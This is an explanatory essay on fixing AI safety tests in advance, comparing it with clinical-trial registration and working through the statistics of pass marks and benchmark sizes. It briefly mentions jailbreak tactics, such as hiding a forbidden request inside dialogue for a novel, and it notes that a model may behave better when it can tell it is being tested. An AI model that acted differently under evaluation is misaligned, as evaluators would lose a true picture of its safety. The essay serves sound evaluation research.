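# Pre-registered acceptance tests for AI safety mechanisms

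## What it means to fix a safety test in advance

Companies that build large AI models also build safeguards, which are mechanisms meant to make an AI system safer, such as training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, a filter that screens questions and answers, or a monitor that watches for misuse. Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety results before it deploys a new model, as Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). A pre-registered acceptance test is stricter because the developer must write down the test, the analysis and the result that would count as a pass, and file the document with a date, before running the test. If the safeguard falls short, the developer may not claim that it works.

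In medicine, most jurisdictions already require researchers to register the methods and analysis plans of clinical trials in advance, according to *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for testing AI systems proposed by Carro, Burnell and colleagues. The practice is rare in AI safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions change safety scores, calls it "virtually non-existent", although the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has said that it pre-registers some of its work.

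### What a safety claim leaves open

Suppose a company announces that its filter stops the model from helping with chemical weapons. That statement leaves out most of what someone would need to check it.

The sentence does not identify the model. Developers save many versions during training, and the one they test may differ from the one they sell. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want authors to state whether they tested a training version, a version with its refusals relaxed, or the product. The sentence also does not identify the users. Companies may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms and to different customers, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate verdict for each major configuration.

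A test's result also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If a forbidden request succeeds once in a hundred tries, a single try will almost certainly fail, but 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) bases this calculation on a published comparison that gave one attack method 392 tries per request and its rival one. The paper also reports an experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, using 160 requests from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues. The earlier study had reported success on 31% of the requests with one plain try each. In the new experiment, with fifty tries each and a setting that makes the model's answers more random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

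The scorer matters as much. Most tests use another AI model as the judge, and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The judge reports a 60% success rate for one system, because it more often counts failed attacks as successes, and 46% for the other, because it more often misses successful ones.

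Finally, the company has to define what counts as help. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that Chu and colleagues had labelled as forbidden political activity, and found that only one clearly broke the rules of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A model that answered the other nine had arguably done nothing wrong.

Kaur treats a harm rate as the joint result of the model, the attack method, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

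### Terms

An acceptance test has a stated pass mark, fixed in advance, that a system must meet before anyone accepts it for use or makes a claim about it. For example, a hospital might set the pass mark for a new infusion pump at 5% and refuse the pump until it has kept within that margin of the set dose for a day.

Pre-registration means making a dated record of the question, method, analysis and decision rule before the results are known. For example, a psychologist uploads a plan to a public time-stamped archive before recruiting volunteers. The plan can stay private for a while, and researchers may still depart from it or explore their data. Carro and colleagues explain that the purpose is to let readers distinguish the results of planned analyses from those the researchers found along the way.

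In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail. A chemist might, for example, spend a day disguising a forbidden question as dialogue for a novel. Unlike a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, red-teaming lets the attacker react to what the model does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this back-and-forth as a key element of the method. A regression suite is a stored set of tests that a developer reruns after every change to catch anything the change has broken. For example, each time engineers update the filter, they send it every request that fooled an earlier version.

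A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each one requires. Under a typical clause, if a model can help a novice make a known chemical weapon, the company would not release it without safeguards of a stated strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, describes a typical framework as a set of "if-then commitments". Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

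### Claim gates and release gates

A test can serve as a claim gate, which limits what a company may say about a safeguard, or as a release gate, which determines whether the company may release the model. A company could satisfy a claim gate by saying only that its filter is unproven, but a release gate might still stop it from releasing the model. A filter could also pass its test while the company holds the model back because of an unrelated danger.

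Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, restrict safety claims whose supporting material cannot be checked. They separate descriptive claims (the model scored X on a test) from normative ones (the model is safe enough). Authors who make normative claims would have to release the supporting material or show it in confidence to a panel. Authors who can do neither could still mention the result as background, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate. The conference would take no view on release.

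*Located but Not Releasable* (2026), a machine-learning study, gives a small-scale example of a claim gate. Before each experiment, its researchers archived a file of pass marks, test sets and the exact wording of the claim for each possible outcome, with a digital fingerprint that would expose later edits. One early check required usable measurements in at least 25 of 50 simulated worlds. Only 11 worlds had them, and the study reports a fail.

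A case from 2026 shows what can happen when a release gate has no agreed test. In mid-June the US government barred Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared users could get around the safeguards, and that Anthropic responded by switching both models off worldwide. A source told Axios that Fable had already been through government testing and had approval, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. A second Fortune (2026) report said that Anthropic restored global access to Fable about two weeks later. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, a commentary from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes the government's conduct as improvised and its concerns as passing through informal back channels. An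 agreed test would have given both sides a stated standard for judging new evidence, while leaving officials free to act on it.

### A test plan for the filter

Here is what the company with the chemical-weapons filter might file before testing. Every detail is invented.

| Item | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | "With the filter on, the model gives usable help with making a listed chemical weapon in fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests. Ten skilled testers with 20 hours each failed to obtain such help." |
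| System version | Model 4.1 with filter build 7, as customers meet it on the public chat site. The claim does not cover the version for business customers. |
| Threat | An adult with a chemistry degree and a paid account, writing in any language, without access to the model's internal files. |
| Procedure and tester's budget | Part A: outside chemists write dangerous requests that the company has never seen, and send each one once. Part B: ten red-teamers work separately for 20 hours each and adapt to the filter. Ten more, equally skilled, attack the model with the filter off. Part C: the chemists send harmless chemistry questions. |
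| Scoring rule | An answer counts as harmful if it contains a correct step that the asker needs and that standard textbooks omit, even if a refusal surrounds it. |
| Sample size | Part A: 3,700 requests, none a paraphrase of another. Part B: ten attempts with the filter on and ten with it off. Part C: 1,000 questions. |
| Pass mark | No harmful answer in part A, or in part B with the filter on. The filter blocks at most 20 of the harmless questions. If fewer than eight testers succeed with the filter off, the test is void. |
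| Limit on retries | Two runs in all. Every run that starts counts, including one that the company abandons. The second run uses new requests and new testers. |
| Judges | Two chemists with no ties to the company, who do not know whether the filter was on. A third settles disagreements. |
| After a failure | The company publishes the result and drops the claim. It may say only: "The filter failed our test for chemical-weapons requests." The decision on release follows the company's safety framework. |
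| Departures from the plan | The company logs each change, with date and reason, before collecting the data it affects. Later changes appear in the final report and cannot turn a fail into a pass. |
| Expiry | The claim lapses when the company changes the model or the filter, until the new version passes. |

The limit of two runs keeps a company from repeating the test until it passes by luck. A filter that lets through one dangerous request in a thousand has about a 2.5% chance of handling 3,700 requests without a mistake, so two runs give it a little under a 5% chance of a false pass. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking the work of AI research agents, addresses the same problem by giving each project a fixed error budget. Every audit uses part of that budget once it starts, even if nobody finishes it.

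Part B counts as ten trials, however many messages the testers send, because an expert who adjusts each message to the last reply is making one long attempt. Kaur warns that counting the messages separately is the most likely way to inflate such a result in the evaluator's favour. Ten failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about one in four, so the claim covers only what the ten testers did. The test includes attacks with the filter off because, if testers cannot get dangerous help even then, their failure with the filter on is no evidence that it works. It also includes harmless questions because a filter that blocks all chemistry would otherwise pass.

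### Three freedoms that the plan removes

Without a plan, a company can choose its test after seeing the results. For example, it could send the filter five sets of requests and publish only the results for the set on which the filter did best. Carro and colleagues list similar practices, such as testing a model on material from its own training data or comparing it only with rivals that make it look good. They note that the largest developers, in the reports accompanying their models, give little reason for their choice of tests and do not disclose whether they ran others.

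Choosing the analysis afterwards is harder to spot, because every number in the report can be true. The company might drop ambiguous answers, switch judges, or average over languages to hide a bad result in one of them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* counts 29 analytic choices in its own design and finds that the scoring method alone could create or reverse an apparent effect. Even careful researchers can leave gaps in their plans. The log of *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage that AI agents cause, lists five gaps in the first version of its plan, including one criterion that could be passed vacuously. The researchers closed all five in a second version before they queried any of the models reserved for the final test.

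Without a written pass mark, a company can still decide what counts as success after seeing the results. Suppose the filter gives three harmful answers in 3,700. That is fewer than one in a thousand, so the company could sincerely call it a success. Under the plan above, the filter fails, because three harmful answers in 3,700 are weak evidence that the true rate is below one in a thousand. Current practice leaves plenty of room for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults OpenAI's framework for listing only "potential" tests of its safeguards, without saying what evidence would be enough. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to begin by stating which actions a safeguard must prevent, and by which actors, but they judge whether the evidence is sufficient only in the last of its five steps, so a developer could follow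 all five without setting a pass mark in advance.

A dishonest company can still run the test in private, see that it passes, and register the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that letting outside reviewers demand changes to the plan makes this harder, because the secret results then no longer fit the revised plan.

### What a plan cannot supply

Fixing a test in advance does not ensure that it measures the right thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining a harmful answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise and anyone could apply it, so a company could pre-register a test based on it and pass honestly, even though the definition has nothing to do with safety.

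Real mistakes are less obvious. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out assumptions behind any argument from tests to safety, and the filter plan depends on several of them. The plan assumes that it covers every relevant route to harm, but a plan about listed weapons leaves out toxic industrial gases. It uses written instructions as a proxy for the real danger, which is somebody making a weapon. It also assumes that 20 hours of effort will uncover what a determined attacker would find in a month. Finally, the results may be misleading if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better because of it.

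Fixing the list of harms in advance can make an omission harder to notice. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that testers who work only within the list will miss any harm outside it, however thorough they are. He found such a gap in a current model with downloadable weights, which gave harmful answers to non-English requests that English benchmarks miss.

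### The case for the gate and the case against it

The argument for a gate starts from a financial conflict of interest. The company that builds the filter usually also designs the test, runs it and writes the announcement, and it profits from a favourable result. Carro and colleagues compare this with the position of drug makers, whose incentives led them to hide or play down evidence that a drug did not work or had side effects. If the test plan is registered, outsiders can check the announcement against it without having to trust the company's motives.

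Critics doubt that current measurements are reliable enough to support a pass mark fixed in advance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI testing "are only beginning to emerge". The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) declines to rank safeguards by effectiveness, because researchers are still working out how to measure how well they hold up against new attacks. A pass mark set under those conditions may be arbitrary, and it will produce both false passes and false fails, which keep useful products from people. Once everyone knows the mark, developers can build for the test. The public may also find a pass more reassuring than it should be, which is the "false sense of security" that Barnett and Thiergart warn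 against. And a company that sets its own pass mark can change it when it becomes inconvenient.

Both sides predict how people will behave once a pass mark exists. Medicine, car testing, machine learning and several AI companies have fixed tests in advance, some for decades. Their records show whether the pass marks were kept and whether the products tested were safer.

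## Medicine and psychology: what changed when studies were registered

Medical researchers began registering trials because the published record gave doctors a distorted picture of which treatments work. Part of the distortion came from studies that were never published. Researchers published 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results but only 48% of those with negative ones, according to figures from De Vries and colleagues cited in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*.

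Published trials could also be misleading, because most trials measure many outcomes. By convention, researchers call a difference between two groups of patients statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A useless drug judged on one outcome therefore has about a 5% chance of appearing to have an effect. With twelve unrelated outcomes, the chance of an apparent effect, good or bad, on at least one of them is 46%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can report the one that showed an effect and leave out the other eleven.

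### How trial registration works

A trial registry is a free public database in which researchers describe a trial before they recruit patients. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) sets out the 20 required items that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of editors from leading journals, adopted that year. The items include the treatment, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the main result the trial is meant to evaluate. Researchers must also state when they will measure that outcome. They would write "blood pressure at 12 months", for example, because "blood pressure" alone would let them pick the month with the best readings.

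The editors gave researchers a strong reason to register trials. Their journals would consider a trial that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. This was a claim gate, while regulators still decided which drugs companies could sell. Many researchers and sponsors feared the extra work, but Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007) reported in a second *Update on Trials Registration* that large numbers complied. ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest registry, held 13,153 trials before the policy and 22,714 one month after it took effect.

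In the United States, registration then became a legal duty, which the official summary *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule* dates to 27 September 2007. The law is looser than the editors' rule because it generally allows researchers to register up to 21 days after the first participant enrols, according to the registry's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The registry also accepts entries for trials that have already finished, so readers have to compare the dates to see whether the plan came first.

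A registry entry fixes less in advance than the plan for the chemical-weapons filter in the previous section. Its 20 items include neither the statistical analysis nor the result that would count as success. Pick, Takola and colleagues note in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* that registration in medicine is meant more to keep a record of every study than to fix the analysis in advance.

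### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) is the best-known evidence that registration changed results. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

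Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome, which supports the idea that registration caused the drop. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate of 57%.

However, registration began for all the trials at the same time, so any other change around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin considered several alternatives. The later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Unpublished studies are also an unlikely explanation, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved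 in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin conclude that they cannot call the link causal.

Their list of trials gives two more reasons for caution. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measurements such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can usually change more easily than it can prevent deaths or heart attacks. Only four of the 25 later trials had a primary outcome of that kind. Also, 12 of the later trials received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry. Their researchers must have registered them some time after planning began, so these trials are a weak test of what happens when researchers commit at the start.

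Disappointing results are also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 of them, and 33 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Even if registration caused the drop, nobody knows how many of the 17 early successes were false positives.

### When nobody checks the entries

A registry entry prevents selective reporting only if somebody compares it with the published paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they found the most recent plan dated before the trial began, listed its outcomes and searched the paper for each one. If the paper declared a change to an outcome, they counted that outcome as correctly reported.

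Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies, and 13 had left out at least one planned primary outcome. The papers also included 365 new outcomes, an average of more than five per trial, without identifying them as new. The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Editors from all five journals had signed the 2007 statement that welcomed the success of registration.

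COMPare had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether registration reduced outcome switching. The team also counted trivial and serious changes alike, and did not judge whether the changes made the treatments look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that included eight studies of the effect of switching, which found that it favoured significant results in about half of the trials. Still, the COMPare team could detect the switches only because the original plans were on file. Checking took between one and seven hours per trial, which is very little compared with the work of running one.

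Enforcement of the US law has been weak as well. Sponsors generally have to register a trial and post its results within a year of finishing. The FDA (2026), the US drug regulator, found no posted results for 29.6% of the trials that very likely fall under this rule. In March 2026 it sent more than 2,200 companies and researchers reminders to comply voluntarily. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory workers, the agency sent warnings in 2013 and 2014, did not send the next batch until 2020, and had issued three formal notices by August 2021.

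Researchers mostly followed the rules that someone enforced. They registered their trials because journal editors would otherwise refuse their papers. Neither the journals nor the regulator put similar pressure on them to report the planned outcomes or post the results, and many researchers did not do so.

### Registered reports

A researcher can pre-register a study and still not publish it if the results are disappointing. Registered reports, a format that psychology journals introduced in 2013, address this by having the journal decide whether to publish a study before there are any results.

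Researchers first submit only their introduction and methods. Reviewers assess the question and the design, and can ask for changes while changes are still possible. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers carry it out as agreed. Afterwards, the reviewers read the full paper and check that it followed the plan or explained any departures. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, describe a parapsychology journal that tried a version of this process in the 1970s, before it had its current name.

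Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Honest research could hardly produce the first figure. Researchers commonly plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) points out that about 20% of such studies would therefore fail to confirm their hypothesis even if every hypothesis were true. If only half of the hypotheses were true, and 5% of the tests of false ones came out positive, about 43% of the studies would report a positive result. That is close to the rate for registered reports, although nobody knows what share of psychologists' hypotheses is true.

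The two groups of papers differed in other ways, however. In *Positive result rates in psychology*, a 2019 talk by Scheel about an earlier version of the count, 42 of 68 registered reports repeated a previous study, and none of the ordinary papers did. Researchers often repeat a study because they doubt it, so one would expect more of these studies to fail. Among registered reports that tested something new, 54% had positive results, which is far below 96%. Researchers may also choose the format when they are unsure of their hypothesis, because it guarantees publication whatever the result. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the plan from the effects of early review and guaranteed publication, since a registered report includes all three.

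### Pre-registration without a promise to publish

Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, tried to isolate the effect of the pre-registered plan by excluding registered reports and matching 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 studies without pre-registration from the same year that cited similar work. They expected fewer positive results in the pre-registered group, but the rates were almost identical, at 69% and 68%. The pre-registered studies were larger, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and their researchers had more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed.

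This result is less damaging to pre-registration than it looks, because the researchers measured the two groups differently. For the pre-registered studies, they counted only results that matched a hypothesis in the plan. Ordinary papers have no such list, so they counted nearly every result, including minor ones that may never have been meant as tests. These probably lowered the rate for ordinary papers. People who choose to pre-register may also be more careful to begin with, which would bias the comparison in the other direction, because some of the apparent benefits of the plan would come from their care.

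Two newer studies found somewhat lower rates of success with pre-registration. Bennett and colleagues examined 2,006 sports-science papers published in 2024. Among those with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 61 of 134 pre-registered papers (46%) and 608 of 1,072 others (57%), a difference Bennett and colleagues describe as negligible in size. Clear failures were almost twice as common in the pre-registered group (28% against 15%). *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of research linking brain measurements to psychological traits, found at least one significant effect in 81% of pre-registered studies and 97% of the rest. Only 26 of its 515 studies were pre-registered, so a few papers could change the 81% figure considerably.

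Bennett and colleagues also compared the pre-registered papers with their original plans. In 93 of the 134, the plan contained no hypothesis or a different one from the paper. Pre-registration may have had such a small effect because most of these researchers had not committed in advance to the hypothesis they reported. Pick and colleagues describe an analysis by Brodeur and co-authors (2024) that supports this explanation. It found that pre-registered studies avoided p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result, only when the researchers had filed a specific analysis plan.

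Vagueness has been a problem from the start. In 2005 De Angelis and colleagues complained that some drug companies had entered "investigational drug" in the field for the drug's name. In the filter example, a company could be similarly vague by promising to test "a range of dangerous requests".

Registered reports have the better record, but it is hard to say which feature is responsible. Reviewers can reject a vague plan before the study starts, and they check the finished paper against the plan. Guaranteed publication also removes much of the incentive to search for a positive result.

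### A retraction in 2024

In a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Protzko and co-authors argued that psychologists could produce highly replicable findings by using rigorous methods, and said they had pre-registered their own work. According to Jessica (2024), in a statistics blog post titled *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after an investigation that began with a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer and lasted more than seven months.

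According to the retraction notice quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the retracted paper's authors misstated the hypotheses that the project was designed to test and reported their data and analyses incompletely. They also had not pre-registered the measures and analyses behind the claim in its title, and had chosen some of them "with knowledge of the data".

The retraction shows how easily a statement that a study was pre-registered can get past reviewers, though it does not show that rigorous methods fail to make findings more replicable. When a project has plans for many experiments, readers tend to assume that those plans cover the headline claim. An AI company could leave the same impression by registering tests of several safeguards and then announcing that its model is safe overall, a claim none of the tests addressed.

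### Pre-registered tests of poor theories

Szollosi and co-authors (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* They reject the argument that pre-registration solves statistical problems, such as the risk of a false positive rising as researchers run more tests. They also reject the more modest argument that writing a plan makes researchers think harder about their theories. In their view, a test is informative only if its statistical model closely matches the theory behind it, and a plan does not improve a poor match.

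Suppose a psychologist believes that loneliness makes people feel physically cold, and pre-registers the prediction that lonely volunteers will choose soup over salad. The plan stops the psychologist from switching to a different food after seeing the results. But people choose soup for many reasons, so the result would be weak evidence about loneliness either way.

Supporters of pre-registration can accept most of this. In *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, Nosek and colleagues (2019) defend pre-registration, as Carro and colleagues do, because it separates planned from unplanned research, which is useful even when the theory is weak. But Szollosi and co-authors are right that somebody still has to ask whether the test is a good one. Reviewers of registered reports do this before the study begins, but nobody has to do it for an ordinary registry entry.

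### What carries over to AI safeguards

Experience in medicine and psychology suggests that an AI developer's test plan should be specific enough for an outsider to spot a departure from it, and that someone independent should compare the plan with the published claim. That person or body needs some power over the developer, as journal editors had over researchers who wanted to publish. A developer could also copy registered reports by having outside experts review the test plan and agree beforehand to publish the result even if the safeguard fails.

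Other parts of the medical model transfer less well. A drug stays the same after its trial, so a result from 2015 still applies to the pill sold today. An AI company can change its model or its filter within days, which is why the claim in the filter plan lapses after any change. Regulators already face this difficulty with medical software that manufacturers keep updating. Attackers also adapt. People who learn how a filter works can look for ways around it and share them, whereas publishing a heart trial does not make heart disease harder to treat.

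Unlike a drug, an AI model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. In drug trials, researchers often hide from patients and doctors who is receiving the real treatment, because either group's expectations may affect the results. Researchers testing an AI model would have to hide the test from the model as well, and registering the plan does not help them do that.

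## A clean result on 520 prompts: how much testing a pass mark needs

A company testing a safeguard can calculate in advance how many prompts to send the model, just as researchers calculate how many patients they need before a drug trial. Suppose the company uses AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 harmful requests, and gets no harmful answers. That result supports some claims about the safeguard but not others, and the company can work out which before it runs the test.

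### The bound for zero failures

Assume that the safeguard fails with the same probability p on every prompt, and that the prompts are independent, so the result on one gives no information about the next. The chance of no failure on one prompt is 1 − p, and the chance of no failure on n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

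(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%. The company can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its safeguard fails on fewer than 0.6% of prompts like those in AdvBench. A million such prompts could still produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The chance that this safeguard is below the bound also depends on what people knew about it before the test.

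Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as four in 1,000 for a larger series, or 12 in 100 for a smaller one.

Researchers can also use the rule before a study begins to work out what a clean result would show. In the painkiller study *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, researchers planned on 1,250 patients because they thought they could include that many within two years. They calculated that if none of those patients had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000, with 95% confidence. But they expected about 16 liver problems in such a group, so they added comparison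 groups. A developer who expects a safeguard to fail occasionally also needs more than a rule that only covers zero failures.

### Choosing the number of prompts and the failures allowed

Suppose the company wants to claim a failure rate below 1%, and its test sends 299 prompts and allows no failures. A safeguard that fails exactly 1% of the time passes with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, so the false-pass rate is about 5%. A safeguard that fails 0.1% of the time passes with probability 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 74%, so the test rejects it about 26% of the time.

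Adding prompts while still allowing no failures would make false fails more common. The company can instead allow a few failures and add enough prompts to hold the false-pass rate at 5%. If p is the chance of failure on each prompt, the chance of exactly k failures in n prompts is the number of ways to choose k prompts from n, multiplied by pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Adding up the chances for every permitted number of failures gives the chance of a pass.

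| Prompts | Failures allowed | Safeguard at 1% passes | Safeguard at 0.5% passes | Safeguard at 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

With 628 prompts and two permitted failures, the good safeguard almost always passes. A safeguard that fails on 0.5% of prompts also satisfies the claim, but it fails this test 61% of the time. A company whose safeguard is only slightly better than the pass mark needs many more prompts to show it.

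The tolerance matters as much as the arithmetic. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, set a tolerance of 20% for false alarms before the test. It found none in 20 components, calculated an upper limit of 13.9% for the false-alarm rate and recorded "safety confirmed". This followed the rule, but a reader who saw only the label might imagine a much stricter standard.

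### Unrecorded retries

The 5% false-pass rate applies to a single run. Suppose a company has a safeguard that fails 1% of the time, runs the 299-prompt test ten times with fresh prompts, and reports only the runs that pass. It has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one pass to report.

*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to testing AI coding systems, illustrates the same effect with invented scores. In its example, a model averages 0.33 over 100 runs, but the best of ten runs scores 0.93.

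If the company declares ten runs in advance, it can compensate by limiting the false-pass rate of each run to 0.5%. Each run then needs 528 prompts with no failures. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, makes similar corrections across every comparison, including those the user might prefer to leave out. The filter plan counts abandoned runs because nobody can correct for runs that the company never recorded.

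### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur treats a test as a way to decide between two possible harm rates. Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company, but the derivation is simple enough for readers to check by hand.

Suppose the model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. The probability of a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.99⁵²⁰ at the higher rate and 0.995⁵²⁰ at the lower rate. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or about 0.07. Someone who began with even odds should now put the chance of the higher rate at about 7%.

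If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is weak evidence because both models would probably produce one. The worse model would do so 59% of the time and the better model 77% of the time. The ratio is 0.77, so the same person should lower their probability that the model is the worse one only from 50% to 44%.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of prompts required:

n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

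Here p is the higher rate, r is the lower rate divided by p, and τ is the likelihood ratio the tester wants to reach. If the lower rate is half the higher one, the tester needs 458 prompts to cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold when that rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%.

Kaur derives τ from how much worse one error is than the other. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, τ should be 0.01. The regulator then needs 915 prompts at a rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. This partly answers the objection that pass marks are arbitrary, because the regulator has to state its reasons as numbers that others can dispute.

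The starting odds are also open to dispute. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should use what they already know about a risk, and that deliberately cautious bounds can lead to worse decisions later. A developer that has tested five earlier versions of a filter knows something about the sixth. But it could choose favourable starting odds after seeing the result, so a test plan that uses starting odds should fix them in advance.

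### Where larger benchmarks stop helping

Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts. Under that limit, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about one in 72,000. Halving the odds is a lenient standard, and with the regulator's stricter τ of 0.01, the boundary rises to about one in 11,000.

Kaur recommends that, for dangers that might be this rare, developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Kaur does not say that any particular danger, such as help with chemical weapons, is this rare, because nobody has good measurements.

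One harmful answer in 520 prompts can be more or less informative than a clean result, depending on the two failure rates being compared. If the lower rate is half the higher one, both results change the odds by the same factor, in opposite directions, when the higher rate is about 0.13%. Below that, one failure should change the odds more. At 0.1%, for example, one failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by 1.30.

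If one model fails half as often as another, a single failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the safer model whenever the other model's failure rate is above about 0.27%. For example, a model with a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average and a model with a 0.5% rate between two and three, so a single failure fits the 0.5% model better. Allowing one or two failures in an acceptance test is therefore compatible with a strict claim about the failure rate.

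If the claim is instead that the model can never give a certain kind of help, one harmful answer that testers can reproduce is strong evidence against it, while a clean result is almost no evidence for it.

### Eight benchmarks compared with the requirement

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test sets. Seven had at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the false-pass rate below 5% for a model with a 1% harm rate. For a 0.1% harm rate, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts, and the largest set had 2,100.

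Showing that a model's harm rate has fallen takes more prompts than showing that it is below a set limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs 3,679 prompts for each version of the model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the developer would detect the fall only 23% of the time. A company could therefore have enough data to show that its new filter fails on fewer than 1% of prompts, but not enough to show that the filter halved the failure rate.

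The audit uses only the test sets' sizes and assumed harm rates, and does not rank the sets by quality. One set, XSTest, contributes 250 safe prompts that measure whether a model refuses too much. Another, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions.

### Skilled attackers instead of more prompts

A red-team exercise can provide much more evidence per trial than a benchmark prompt. Kaur gives the example of a team that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds between a harm rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05% by the same factor.

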